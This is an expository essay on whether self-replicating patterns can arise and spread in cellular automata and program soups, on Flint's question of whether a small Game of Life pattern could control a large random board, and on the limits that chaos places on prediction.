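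In 2000 Gotts found a group of 58 cells, the catacryst, in which several switch engines together set off a new one every 47,616 steps. Each new engine eventually stops but runs longer than the last, so the number of on cells grows with the square of time. He later described small patterns whose growing parts resemble a population of individuals in a varied environment. He suggested that similar networks of interactions might have come before natural selection in the real world.

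These experiments make Conway's expectation more plausible, because they show that a few dozen cells can start elaborate growth that nobody designed. But they don't show replication. A catacryst makes switch engines but no other catacrysts, just as a glider gun makes gliders but no other guns. The switch engines pass nothing on to successors, so selection can't act on them.

A switch engine also faces obstacles in a real sparse field that it wouldn't meet on an empty grid. At a density of one on cell in a billion, it would hit a block or blinker after travelling very roughly 10^25 cells, and the collision might destroy it. By then it could have laid more than 10^24 blocks. Stephen Silver's *Life Lexicon*, an online glossary, says self-reproducing patterns might eventually dominate a sparse field, but calls it doubtful that they could cope with the junk switch engines leave behind. Debris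 from the simplest growing patterns may therefore stop the replicators that Conway expected later from spreading.

### Demons

Some other rules clearly do produce a takeover. The mathematician David Griffeath devised the cyclic cellular automaton, in which each cell has one of several colours, numbered in a circle so that 0 follows the highest number. At each step, a cell moves to the next colour if at least one of its four orthogonal neighbours already has that colour. Otherwise it keeps its colour.

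From a random start with 16 colours, about 77 percent of cells do nothing at the first step, because no neighbour has the colour that would change them. Small patches grow where the colours happen to line up. Eventually spirals appear, turn steadily and spread until they cover the board. A. K. Dewdney, who described the rule in *Scientific American* in 1989, called these spirals demons.

The core of a demon is a ring of cells in which each cell has a neighbour exactly one colour ahead of it. With eight colours, the smallest rings have eight cells:

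```
start       next step

0 1 2       1 2 3
7 . 3       0 . 4
6 5 4       7 6 5
```

Every cell in the ring changes to the next colour at every step, because a cell of that colour is always next to it. No cell can change faster, and nothing outside the ring can interrupt the cycle.

Suppose a cell just outside the ring has colour 4 and nothing else is changing it. Its neighbour in the ring cycles through all eight colours, so the neighbour reaches 5 within eight steps. The outer cell then changes to 5 as its neighbour changes to 6, the colour the outer cell needs next. From then on, the outer cell changes at every step, staying one colour behind its neighbour, and no other cell can remove it from the demon. It brings the cells beyond it into the demon in the same way, so the demon's region grows outward and never shrinks.

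Longer rings can also turn forever, but some of their cells cannot change until a neighbour does, so they run more slowly and a faster demon captures them. Two demons that both change at every step cannot capture each other's cells, so they meet at a fixed border. An infinite random board contains infinitely many of these full-speed demons, which together take over the whole board, though each holds only a patch.

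Chance matters more on a finite board. With eight colours, a given square of nine cells has about a one in a million chance of starting with a full-speed ring, so a board of a million cells should start with about one ring of that shape. With 16 colours, the chance for any particular 16-cell ring is about 1 in 6 × 10^17, so rings have to form later, as patches grow and join. A small board may freeze before that happens. In one dimension, the cells sit in a single row with no room for a ring, and Robert Fisch proved that with five or more colours every cell eventually stops changing.

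Demons hardly count as replicators, because a demon converts its surroundings to its own rhythm but never produces a second core. Destroying the ring at the centre early enough would therefore end the whole spiral. The cyclic automaton does show that something can spread through any possible arrangement of debris, as the argument about ash requires, but its rule makes this easy.

### Evoloops

Real replicators do take over in the evoloop, which Hiroki Sayama published in 1999. He developed it from Langton's self-replicating loop. A loop in both systems is a square channel with walls on either side, and a string of signals circulates inside it. It reproduces as follows:

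1. Whenever the string passes one corner, a copy of it travels out along an arm.
2. Some signals make the arm grow straight ahead and others make it turn left, so the arm builds one side of a new square each time the string comes round.
3. After three turns the arm closes on itself. The link to the parent breaks, and a string is left circulating in the new loop.

The number of "straight ahead" signals sets the length of each side, so offspring inherit their parent's size. But Langton's loops can't evolve, and dead loops remain inside the colony.

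Sayama added a dissolving state. When a loop malfunctions, this state appears and spreads along the loop until nothing is left, which makes room for new loops. He also changed the rule for collisions. When an arm runs into another loop, it sometimes closes early or ends up with a changed string, and the resulting loop has a different size, which it passes on to its offspring. The rule contains no randomness, so all the mutations come from collisions between loops.

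A loop with sides half as long needs about half as many steps to build a copy, since the string has half as far to travel for each side. It also needs a quarter of the area, so it has room to copy more often and its arm is less likely to hit something. Collisions sometimes produce larger loops, but these copy more slowly and need more space. When Sayama ran a population of large loops, smaller ones appeared and displaced them, until the smallest kind that could copy itself filled nearly the whole space.

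Measured by number of copies and by volume, the evoloop experiment is the clearest case of a replicator winning through selection, and size alone was enough to predict the winner. But the experiment started with a loop that Sayama had built, on an empty board, where nothing much larger or more sophisticated than the smallest loop had any advantage. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the 25 years after evoloops, lists later studies of loops in hostile environments and of loops that protect themselves. Either change could favour traits other than speed and small size.

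### Replication that nobody designed

Loops like Sayama's were designed, but replicators arise without a designer in a simple automaton called the Outlier rule. Yang found the rule through a computer search for varied behaviour. As in Life, each cell is on or off and its eight neighbours affect its next state, but which neighbours are on matters as well as how many.

Yang reported structures that seemed to reproduce. To check this, Hintze and Bohm worked out which cells in the previous step had been necessary to switch on each on cell. They used these links to build a family tree of clusters, meaning groups of on cells that touch. They counted a cluster as a replicator only if it led to at least two exact copies of itself, neither of which descended from the other.

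Hintze and Bohm ran the rule for 20,000 steps on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 cells whose opposite edges join, starting from a single cluster of five cells. This starting cluster produced 433 copies of itself in the first 10,000 steps, but none reproduced. The third cluster to appear, which they call c2, turned up 2,439 times over the same period, and its family tree reached 15 generations. Over the first ten generations, each generation had about 1.5 times as many copies as the one before.

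Hintze and Bohm also found that the fastest copiers did not start the lineages that replicated most. Four of the original c2's offspring reproduced. Two of them had taken 675 steps to form and two had taken 778, yet the quicker pair's descendants produced only 96 replication events, against 125 for the slower pair's. The two quick branches spread along roughly the same horizontal line, where their descendants kept colliding, while the slow branches spread diagonally into emptier space. The quick branches lost the advantage of copying sooner because they had too little room for new copies. This fits the argument that a lineage limited by space benefits from copying faster only if its frontier also moves faster.

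Whether these replicators took over is less clear. Copying persisted and the active region filled the grid, but no single replicator dominated by number. The replicator c2 was one of 966,208 kinds of cluster found in the run, and interactions behind the frontier became chaotic. On a much larger grid, new kinds of cluster kept appearing for 75,000 steps. Hintze and Bohm also found 205 c2-like replicators that appeared after step 5,000, including 18 that did not descend from the original c2. These new replicators developed substantially differently from the original, which suggests that replicators were becoming more varied.

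Hintze and Bohm also used a simpler start than a random field. They placed a known cluster on an empty grid, choosing it because it did not die out early. Yang had also obtained replication from random starts, but only when the on cells were thinly scattered, which is the condition Conway thought Life would need.

### How common such rules are

*The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (Yin, 2026) tested all 262,144 two-state rules in which a cell's next state depends on its current state and on how many of its eight neighbours are on. Each run lasted 256 steps on a 64-by-64 grid, starting with 15 or 35 percent of cells on. In 7.69 percent of the rules, the number of separate clusters kept rising or some cluster shape kept reappearing.

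This test is too loose to identify replicators. The Game of Life passes it, even though its random starting fields settle into ash. When Yin ran a sample of the rules for 512 steps instead, 66 percent of those that had failed the first time passed.

A stricter test places a single pattern on an empty grid, confirms that it copies itself, and then removes one cell. If the removal usually stops the copying, the pattern's structure matters, which suggests real self-replication. Of 978 rules, 203 passed. Yin estimates from this that 1.56 percent of all the rules support such replication. In another 571 rules, the pattern copied itself on the empty grid and continued to do so after losing a cell. Those patterns could be more robust replicators, and counting them would raise the estimate to about 6 percent.

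HighLife, one of the rules that passed, differs from the Game of Life only in that a dead cell with six live neighbours also comes to life. This lets a small pattern copy itself, but removing one cell from Yin's example stops it from copying. A replicator this fragile would probably not spread far in a field full of debris.

Across the census, proliferation was most common in rules that switch on few cells and roughly preserve the number that are on. Rules with proliferation also tended to amplify small differences more than other rules did. After Yin flipped one cell, the number of cells that differed from the original run grew by an average factor of 1.81 per step in these rules and 1.39 in the others. The cellular automata that most favor replicators may therefore be among the hardest to predict in detail.

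### Why computation is not enough

Cotler and colleagues built an automaton that can run every program but supports no replicators, even though a program can print its own text. In their design, "heads" move along a single row of cells and compute by reading and rewriting them. They added two restrictions. When two heads meet, both stop. Each head also marks every cell it leaves with an arrow, and any other head that reaches a marked cell stops too.

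Each head can still carry out any computation on its own stretch of the row, but it can't make another head, recruit an existing one or send it a message. It can copy a description of itself any number of times, but no second machine will ever use the copy. In von Neumann's terms, such a world allows a description and a copier, but not a constructor that can build another constructor.

Cotler and colleagues also conjecture that in Life, on every large enough square board whose opposite edges join, at least a fraction δ > 0 of all starting states eventually leads to non-trivial replication. This is a weak claim because δ may be different for each board, so one such state out of the 2^A possible on each board of A cells would satisfy it. Conway's expectation requires replication to become likely as boards get larger, and domination also requires the replicators to spread and last.

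### Soups of programs

The best statistics on replicators arising and taking over come from a relative of cellular automata in which the units are short computer programs. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte programs. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The programs can copy and overwrite bytes, including their own, but the system doesn't reward them for copying themselves. In each round, or epoch, the computer pairs programs at random, joins each pair end to end, runs the result as one program, and separates the halves.

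In a soup without replicators, the bytes look nearly random and compress badly. When a replicator takes over, the soup fills with similar programs and suddenly compresses well. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues used this change to detect takeovers in batches of 1,000 runs:

| Starting soup | Length of run | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with occasional mutations | 16,000 epochs | 40% |
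| Random, with no mutations | 16,000 epochs | about 50% |
| Random | 128 epochs | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 epochs | 22% |

A single working replicator therefore fails to take over about four times out of five, at least within 128 epochs. It may be the second half of a pair, where its partner's code can overwrite it before it runs, or a mutation may break it. But if each new replicator independently had a 22 percent chance of taking over, at least one of ten would succeed 92 percent of the time.

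The takeover is also slower when programs can reach only their neighbours. A successful replicator typically takes over half of a well-mixed soup in a time proportional to the logarithm of the number of programs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues arranged 32,400 programs in a rectangle, where each could interact only with those at most two places away. The time was then proportional to the length of the sides, because replicators could spread only from the edges of the regions they held. Different kinds of replicator could hold different regions and compete at the borders.

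Later replicators sometimes displaced the ones that took over first. In a two-dimensional soup running the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor, the first family of replicators to spread did so by pushing bytes onto a stack. More robust replicators that used the Z80's instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced it later.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other, and that random starts and mutations played a minor part. Members of the same team have since revised that conclusion. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognises a replicator as soon as it appears, even if it dies out before taking over. A variant of the soup went through 5 million programs on average before producing a replicator, while drawing programs at random took 29 million. But when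 the team chose each byte so that half the bytes were instructions, random drawing took 450,000, and a small further adjustment reduced this to 94,000.

Interaction was still necessary for a takeover, since independent programs can't spread into one another. In another experiment, Knierim and colleagues cancelled any interaction that combined copied pieces in too complex a way. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over. Replicators therefore need different conditions to arise than to dominate, and a world can easily have only one of these sets of conditions.

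In SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, self-replicators can take over but apparently don't arise on their own. The shortest replicator Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write was 60 bytes long, or 25 in a modified version of the language. When they put one into the soup, its copies often took over quickly. Without one, the soup was still almost completely random after billions of executions.

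The length of the shortest replicator probably explains much of the difference. In the first language, one random program in 29 million was a replicator, about the chance of guessing three bytes correctly. Guessing 25 bytes would succeed about once in 10^60 attempts, although there may be many other replicators of that length.

These programs also have an easier task than a replicator in Life. As Cotler and colleagues point out, the computer that runs the soup supplies the constructor, so a program only has to copy its own text. A replicator in Life also has to build the machinery from the same cells as everything else. The known replicators in Life are enormous, and nobody has shown how small one could be.

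## Whether a small pattern can control a large random world

Replicators can take over the Game of Life only if something can advance through ash. In 2021 the AI researcher Alex Flint posed a harder version of this problem, which he called the control question. On a square board of 10^30 by 10^30 cells, a designer chooses the state of every cell in one corner, a square of 10^20 by 10^20 cells. All the other cells start on or off at random, and the designer must choose the corner's pattern without seeing them. Can the corner make the whole board look like a giant smiley face after 10^60 steps?

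The designer controls 10^40 of the 10^60 cells, or one in a hundred billion billion. If the pattern in those cells could determine the board's large-scale arrangement, it would dominate the board in a stronger sense than most. A replicator, for example, could fill the board with copies of itself and still be unable to arrange the board into a picture of a face.

### Which pictures are possible

Some patterns in Life, called Gardens of Eden, have no predecessor, so a picture that contained one could never appear. Nearly every picture is also out of reach because the corner has too few possible settings. It has 2^(10^40), and for any given surroundings each setting leads to just one final board, out of 2^(10^60) possible boards. Flint asks only that the final board closely resemble a picture with a short description.

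Richard Kennaway pointed out that no pattern in a corner can do even this for every starting board. If the opposite corner contains the same pattern rotated 180 degrees and the rest of the board is empty, the board looks the same upside down. Life's rule is the same in every direction, so the board will keep that symmetry forever and can never become a smiley face, which looks different upside down. Another commenter noted that a distant part of the board might contain an equally good machine built to draw a frown.

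Flint responded by requiring the corner to succeed for only 99 percent of the possible settings of the random cells, or only 1 percent in an appendix. Kennaway's example is then no longer a problem, because it is one board among an enormous number. The frowning machine is still a problem unless such rivals are rare.

### How rare rivals are

A short calculation suggests that they are. If each cell is on with probability one half, a given pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of appearing at any given place. Ignoring the edges, a board of A cells has A places, so

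```
expected number of copies  =  A / 2ⁿ,   which is at least 1 when   n ≤ log₂(A)
```

Flint's board has 10^60 cells, and log₂(10^60) is about 199, so the board should contain every pattern that fits in a 14-by-14 square, which has 196 cells. The commenter who made this argument used a board 10^60 cells on a side. This squares the number of cells on the board but only doubles the pattern size, to 398 cells, or roughly a 20-by-20 square.

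No one has designed a Life machine that fits in a 14-by-14 square and can do anything clever. If the smallest rival needed 1,000 cells to be exactly right, the expected number of rivals on the whole board would be about 10^−241. A board would need about 2^(10^40) cells to be likely to contain by chance a given pattern the size of the designer's corner.

This argument is strong but not a proof, because it counts copies of only one design, and a great many others might work. A small seed could also grow into something much larger. In a half-filled field, though, a growing seed runs into its surroundings almost at once, and the computer searches of random 16-by-16 patterns have found no replicator. A designer with this board can probably ignore rivals and worry about debris.

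### Why a stray glider is enough

Patterns in Conway's Game of Life can have the computing power they would need to control a large random world. Rendell's *A Universal Turing Machine in Conway's Game of Life* describes a working general-purpose computer inside Life, with two stacks that keep growing to give it unlimited memory. But turning off almost any on cell in such a machine would stop it from working.

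The control question is therefore a test of robustness. A pattern is robust for some outcome, over a range of surroundings, if it reaches that outcome in all of them. A block is slightly robust, because if it loses one cell, the remaining three restore it at the next step. Eaters, small still patterns that absorb gliders and recover, can do more. But a contributor to the forum thread *Brief question about Conway's game of life and AI* points out that they work only when the gliders come from certain directions, and claims that no known structure in Life is robust. A wall that stops everything would solve much of the problem, but nobody has found one.

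A machine could try to watch for danger and respond, as animals do, but this is hard in Life because nothing can travel diagonally through empty space faster than a glider. No warning can therefore overtake a glider along its path in time for the machine to block it. Signals can travel faster along specially built wires, but the wires are as fragile as everything else.

A machine also has no light to see by, so to find out what lies ahead it has to fire something at it, and the shot changes whatever it hits. The collision may set off a burst of activity that spreads unpredictably and sends gliders back. One commenter concluded that clearing a large area of random ash is impossible, because any attempt to identify the debris would alter it.

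A machine need not identify debris to remove it. Firing blindly would be enough if each shot left slightly less ash, on average, than there was before. Flexibility also carries a risk, because a machine that can draw any picture it is instructed to may draw the wrong one after a stray glider changes its instructions.

The designer has plenty of time, since a frontier that crosses 10^30 cells in 10^60 steps can take 10^30 steps for each row. The designer can also leave a wide margin around the machine while the random region settles into ash. Enthusiasts have long suggested filling such a margin with well-spaced blocks. When a glider hits a block, no glider comes out, so each block can stop at least one stray glider.

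### Firing gliders at ash

Hobbyists began trying to clear ash years before Flint asked his question. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, a user called itaibn described a glider gun that survived inside a region of debris and whose gliders gradually cleared a path out. If gliders could clear a path, a replicator might send parts of itself along it.

By January 2015 itaibn had tested this with a script that made long diagonal strips of ash and fired gliders into them one at a time:

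- With a glider every 1,000 steps or every 200 steps, the stream cut a narrow path. In some runs the path reached 10,000 cells.
- At 200 steps apart, it took about 20 gliders to lengthen the path by one cell.
- Gliders 100 or 30 steps apart seemed not to work.
- Alternating a thousand gliders in one lane with a thousand in the next seemed at first to make a wider path, but further runs showed that it didn't.

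These experiments were informal and had no statistical tests, and itaibn warned that a path could grow or shrink by hundreds of cells by chance. At that pace, though, a path across Flint's board would take about 4 × 10^33 steps, a negligible part of the time allowed.

Getting stuck is a much bigger problem than slowness. Some debris acts as an eater and absorbs a regular stream of gliders forever. Itaibn first estimated that a path could run for 2.6 million cells before meeting an eater, but later called this a vast overestimate. Gliders can also build "crystals", regular structures that grow back towards the gun, although the surrounding ash usually broke these up.

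A narrow path isn't enough for building anything large. In 2021 the commenter who had made the counting argument fired gliders slowly along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping that each collision would destroy more ash than it made. But the ash grew back towards the source. Someone who had repeated the experiment with glider guns recognised the shape as a "stalagmite of ash".

Suppose each shot removes one object and leaves m new ones on average. Debris piles up if m is above 1, but if m is below 1, clearing K objects takes about K/(1 − m) shots. A square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells of ash contains about 7,000 objects, so with m = 0.99 it would take about 700,000 shots. At 1,000 steps per shot, a single cleaner would take about 700 times as long as Flint allows for clearing the whole board. To finish in time, the pattern in the corner would have to send out many cleaners, or one that copied itself.

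### Cleaners that check their work

Dave Greene, an experienced builder of Life patterns, had sketched a more careful cleaner in January 2009 in *Ash*, a discussion thread Shintyakov began in 2008. It would sit behind a screen of blocks and test the space outside one cell at a time. Each test would use a reaction that destroyed the most common objects and sent back an "all clear" signal if the cell was empty. If no signal came back, the cleaner would start again from the first cell. If the same test kept failing, perhaps because an eater was absorbing it, the cleaner would switch to a different test.

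No one knows of a suitable test reaction. It would have to work on blinkers at either stage of their cycle and on boats, blocks and beehives in any orientation. Greene thought a reliable cleaner very unlikely to exist, but said that if one did, a replicator equipped with it might dominate an infinite board given unlimited time.

Another contributor to *Life inside the game of life* noted that such a replicator can fail often, as long as it fails less than half the time. Suppose that each attempt at copying either succeeds, leaving two replicators, or wrecks the parent and leaves none. With a 60 percent success rate, the number of replicators grows by a fifth per round on average. A line that starts from one replicator still has a two in three chance of dying out, but the chance that 100 independent lines all die out is about 1 in 4 × 10^17. This assumes that wrecked replicators don't make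 the surrounding ash harder to clear, which they might.

Within about a year of Flint's essay, Greene had become more hopeful. He wrote that enthusiasts had made significant progress, with the latest experiments dating from October 2021. A workable way to clear space was still unproven, but he now considered it much more likely. He thought such a method might let a very slow machine draw the smiley face more than 99 percent of the time.

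In the summer of 2026, an enthusiast was still looking for groups of spaceships (patterns that travel, as gliders do) that could clear ash, according to a post in the thread *Construction Challenges and Ideas*. The enthusiast had found a pair of spaceships that a single block absorbs, which is the opposite of what a cleaner needs. There was no sign of a finished cleaner, so whether a small pattern can control a large random world remains unknown.

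### Whether control takes intelligence

Flint was mainly interested in what kind of pattern could draw a smiley face. He proposed that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so through recognisably AI-like perception, cognition and action. He counts only patterns that could arrange matter into an arbitrary simple shape, which excludes things like an exploding star that affect a huge region without being able to do this.

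If Flint is right, whatever ends up arranging the universe will be intelligent in some sense. Several readers doubted this. Itaibn replied that designing a cleaner might take great ingenuity, but the cleaner itself could follow a fixed routine. Ash contains much the same few kinds of debris everywhere, so a method that works in one place should work in all of them. On this view, the intelligence is in the designer, who may no longer exist.

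Another commenter reached the same view by considering how fast the surroundings change. If they change faster than a machine can think, its observations are out of date before it can use them. It can then reason only about Life in general, which the designer could have done in advance. The commenter imagined a moving wall that destroyed almost everything in its path, followed by crude replicators that tracked their positions and switched on or off to form the face.

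Flint answered that our universe is also much the same everywhere on the largest scale, yet a small device that rearranged it would surely have to be something like an AI. Itaibn thought the scales in between made the difference. Between the atom and the galaxy there are stars, planets and raindrops, which need different handling, and intelligence is useful because it copes with that variety. Life has no such variety between the small debris and the uniform whole, at least on boards small enough to run.

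This seems the better argument for Life. It also implies that Flint should be right when the surroundings are too varied for anyone to list in advance. A machine facing rivals would be in such surroundings, but the cleverest machine still might not win. Itaibn suggested that a designer could use brute-force search to find an arrangement of gliders that pierces defences, and build it into a machine. That machine would then beat rivals that were better at nearly everything else. The demons of the cyclic automaton are an extreme case, because they would absorb a computer as easily as random noise.

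Trees and bacteria are harder to fit into Flint's hypothesis. They began small and transformed the Earth, yet nobody would say they think. Flint counted them as the same kind of pattern as humans and future AIs. He said he had almost called his idea the life hypothesis, and would happily call a robot an AI if it could gather resources and reproduce as well as a bacterium. But including them weakens the hypothesis to little more than the claim that such patterns must resemble living things. It's also doubtful that bacteria pass his test. They filled the air with oxygen, but no small change to a bacterium would have made its descendants draw a face.

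A pattern may spread widely without being able to control what it spreads over. The Game of Life has patterns called spacefillers, which cover an empty board with stripes and can't do anything else. The forecast that replicators will dominate requires only that they can spread, which may not take much intelligence even if control does.

### Physical universality

In 2010 the physicist Dominik Janzing asked a related question, about how far the laws of a world let anyone manipulate the things in it. An automaton is physically universal if any transformation of any finite region can be carried out by setting the cells outside it. A transformation here is a function f that assigns a new content to each possible content of the region, and it is carried out if the region contains f of its starting content after some number of steps t. The same outside setting and the same t must work for every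 starting content. The apparatus has to be made of the same cells as the thing it manipulates, just as laboratory equipment obeys the same physics as the samples.

The Game of Life fails this test. It can carry out any computation, but not every physical operation. For example, if f turns every content into a Garden of Eden, no apparatus can carry out f, because no earlier state leads to a Garden of Eden.

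In 2014 Luke Schaeffer, then a student at MIT, constructed an automaton that passes the test, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson publicized it. In Schaeffer's world, the region's contents break up into particles that fly outward. The apparatus catches them, computes the required result, and sends in other particles timed to assemble it.

Janzing lets the designer set everything in an infinite world except a finite unknown region, while Flint lets the designer set only a small region of a mostly unknown world. An automaton could therefore easily be physically universal even if no small pattern could take it over.

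Physical universality implies that no finite wall around a robust replicator can protect it for ever. If the wall and everything inside it are treated as one region, some arrangement of the outside will change that region into any other pattern, including empty space. That arrangement might be so unlikely that it never occurs, so the replicator could still be safe in practice.

### What carries over to the real universe

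Life differs from known physics in ways that make control easier in some respects and harder in others. For example, Life destroys information. A board with a single on cell and an empty board are both empty after one step, so the earlier state can't be recovered. As far as anyone knows, the basic laws of physics are reversible, so different states always stay different. A machine that tidies one place therefore has to push the disorder somewhere else, usually as heat.

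Some automata, such as Critters, are reversible, and a counting argument shows that the answer to Flint's question would be no for any reversible automaton with two states. With the corner fixed, the other cells can start in 2^(10^60 − 10^40) ways, and because the automaton is reversible, these lead to equally many different final boards. Far fewer boards than that look much like a given smiley face. No corner could therefore guarantee, for 99 percent of starts, a board that matched the picture in more than about 50.000000006 percent of its cells, compared with 50 percent by chance.

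The trouble there comes from the surroundings, which are as disordered as they can be. If only one cell in a thousand were on at the start, the board would contain about 0.011 bits of disorder per cell, and a machine could in principle pack all of it into a little over 1 percent of the board and use the rest for its picture. The real universe is in this more favourable condition. It began in a highly ordered state, its stars still give out usable energy, and a machine can get rid of heat by radiating it into a cold, dark sky.

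Physics also conserves energy, momentum and electric charge, whereas a glider gun in Life makes gliders from nothing. These conservation laws alone make some arrangements impossible, such as a region that contains only negative charges when the available matter is neutral.

On the other hand, real objects are far tougher than Life machines. A rock survives a small knock because the forces between its atoms pull them back into place. Real objects can also meet gently, while in Life even a single glider can start an explosion. And a probe can use light to examine an asteroid ahead of it from a great distance without noticeably disturbing it.

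Flint's board is also much more crowded than space. Averaged over the whole universe, there is about one atom of ordinary matter in every four cubic metres. An expanding lineage would spend most of its time crossing nearly empty space, so Conway's nearly empty field is a better model of its expansion than a half-filled one. A proof that nothing can clear ash in Life would be strong evidence against replicators taking over dense Life fields, but hardly any evidence against probes spreading between the stars.

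## What sensitivity to initial conditions prevents us from predicting

Even if replicators can spread through a world, chaos may prevent anyone from predicting what they will do there. Forecasts fail after anywhere from a dozen bounces for a pinball to about a hundred million years for the Earth's position in its orbit. Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable long after its exact state becomes unpredictable.

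### How fast errors grow

A system is chaotic if it meets three conditions:

- It is deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same future.
- It is bounded, so its state stays within a limited range.
- Two states that start very close together separate exponentially, on average.

If the starting difference is δ, the difference after a time t is roughly

```
d(t) ≈ δ · e^(λt)
```

The number λ is called the Lyapunov exponent, and it is positive in a chaotic system. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a small difference grows by a factor of about 2.7. The growth rate can vary over time. *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems II* (2023) describes trios of stars or black holes that alternate between chaotic stretches and regular ones, and in the regular stretches differences grow more slowly than exponentially.

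A chaotic system has to be bounded because exponential separation alone does little harm to a forecast. The gap between two populations of replicators that double every century grows exponentially, but a 1 percent error in the initial count is still 1 percent after a thousand doublings. In a bounded system, the error eventually becomes as large as the system allows. From then on, a forecast of the exact state is no better than a guess.

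Suppose a forecaster can tolerate an error of Δ. The forecast is useful until d(t) reaches Δ. Setting δ · e^(λt) equal to Δ and taking logarithms gives the prediction horizon:

```
t ≈ (1/λ) · ln(Δ/δ)
```

Measuring the initial state ten times more accurately extends the prediction horizon by ln(10)/λ, or about 2.3 Lyapunov times, however accurate the measurement was before. By contrast, the error of a clock that runs slightly fast grows in proportion to time, so a clock ten times more accurate stays within a minute of the right time for ten times as long.

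In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger (2023) calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the round bumpers. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as the bumpers after 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, a measurement a billion times finer than an atom would delay this by only about 13 bounces.

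### The planets

Planetary motion is also chaotic, even though astronomers can forecast eclipses centuries ahead. In the mid-1980s the French astronomer Jacques Laskar derived equations for the slow change in the shape of each planet's orbit, leaving out the planet's position along it. The equations had 153,824 terms, but his computer could advance them 500 years at a time, whereas a full simulation that includes Mercury needs steps of half a day. In 1989 he reported a Lyapunov time of about 5 million years for the inner planets, as he recounts in *Is the Solar System stable?* (2012). Other teams soon confirmed it with direct simulations.

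An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every 10 million years, reaching about 150 metres after 10 million years and about 150 million kilometres after 100 million. That is the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so by then we cannot predict which side of the Sun the Earth will be on. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* (2015) gives a similar figure of 90 to 150 million years for an error of one centimetre to grow to the same size.

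Better instruments would help only a little. If astronomers knew the Earth's position to within the width of an atom, and knew everything else perfectly, by Laskar's rule they could predict its position about 210 million years ahead instead of 100 million. That is still far short of the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left before it swells into a red giant.

Earth's orbit is much easier to forecast than Earth's position along it. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit* finds the orbit very stable despite the chaos, and in Laskar's long simulations the giant planets' orbits hardly change shape. It isn't certain that the giant planets move chaotically. According to *Are numerical theories irreplaceable?* (2017), Hayes found in 2007 that their motion could be chaotic or regular depending on the starting values he chose, even though all of them fitted the observations.

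Mercury is the planet most likely to end up on a very different orbit. Its fate depends on its eccentricity, which is 0 for a circular orbit and approaches 1 as the orbit gets longer and thinner. Mercury can hit Venus only if its eccentricity exceeds about 0.7. No single simulation could settle whether this will happen, so Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501, each covering 5 billion years and starting from slightly different positions compatible with what astronomers know.

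In about 1 percent of the runs, Mercury's eccentricity rose sharply, and in many of these Mercury hit Venus or the Sun. In one run, a disturbance to Mars also destabilized the orbits of all the inner planets after about 3.4 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 variations of that run. Mars hit the Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit the Earth in 18, and Mars left the Solar System in 5.

The main result is that Mercury has about a 99 percent chance of staying on an orbit much like its present one. The remaining 1 percent is estimated from only about 25 unusual runs, so chance could easily have moved it by 0.2 percentage points either way. A statistical forecast like this doesn't require the exact starting state, but an error in the physical laws used would change it far more than chance would. When Laskar left out general relativity, which slightly changes how fast Mercury's orbit turns,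 the chance of a collision rose to about 60 percent.

### Three black holes

Physics may limit how precisely we can measure the initial state of a chaotic system. The Planck length, about 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres, is the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas of distance to stop applying. In *Gargantuan chaotic gravitational three-body systems and their irreversibility to the Planck length*, Boekholt, Portegies Zwart and Valtonen (2020) asked how often calculating the motion of three bodies that attract one another would require knowing their initial positions more precisely than the Planck length.

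They simulated 1,212 arrangements of three equal masses that start at rest and fall towards each other. The three swing around one another until one escapes and leaves the other two as a pair. They then ran each simulation backwards. Newton's laws hold in both directions of time, so a sufficiently accurate calculation should return to the starting positions. If it didn't, chaos had magnified the computer's rounding errors until they spoiled the result.

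At the precision computers normally use, about half the simulations failed this test. Greater precision helped slowly:

```
log₁₀(share that fail) = 0.029 × log₁₀(ε) + 0.15
```

Here ε is the error the calculation allows. Every ten extra decimal places of precision roughly halve the failure rate. Boekholt and colleagues apply this to black holes of a million solar masses each, about a parsec (3.26 light years) apart. A parsec is about 10⁵¹ Planck lengths, so an error of one Planck length corresponds to ε = 10⁻⁵¹, for which the formula gives a failure rate of about 5 percent.

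Boekholt and colleagues conclude that up to 5 percent of such trios are fundamentally unpredictable. The figure applies only to trios with no overall rotation, and it depends on the assumption that no difference smaller than the Planck length could be known even in principle. The rest are predictable only with measurements far more precise than any real instrument can make.

The overall statistics were reliable here too. The team compared how long each trio lasted in calculations accurate to 6 decimal places and to 70. Individual trios often had very different lifetimes in the two sets, but a standard statistical test showed no difference between the overall distributions. A rough calculation could therefore give the right spread of lifetimes while getting many individual ones wrong.

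Some starting arrangements of three bodies lead to regular rather than chaotic motion. *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos* (2024) compares starting positions only 1/320 of a Planck length apart and still finds regular regions interspersed with chaotic ones. If the bodies start inside a regular region, changes this small don't affect how the system ends. A forecaster therefore needs to know both whether the system can be chaotic and whether its starting state is in a chaotic region.

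### One cell in the Game of Life

The Game of Life seems to offer an even plainer case of sensitivity. Conway found this five-cell pattern, the R-pentomino, in 1969:

```
.##
##.
.#.
```

According to LifeWiki's *R-pentomino*, this five-cell pattern runs for 1,103 steps before settling and leaves 116 live cells. Every other shape of up to five cells joined edge to edge settles within ten steps. If we remove the R-pentomino's bottom cell, the other four become a beehive on the second step and never change again.

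Some differences disappear instead of growing, because Life destroys information. LifeWiki's *List of long-lived methuselahs* includes other five-cell patterns, called the R-pentomino's grandparents, that turn into the R-pentomino after two steps. They last 1,105 steps and also end with 116 cells.

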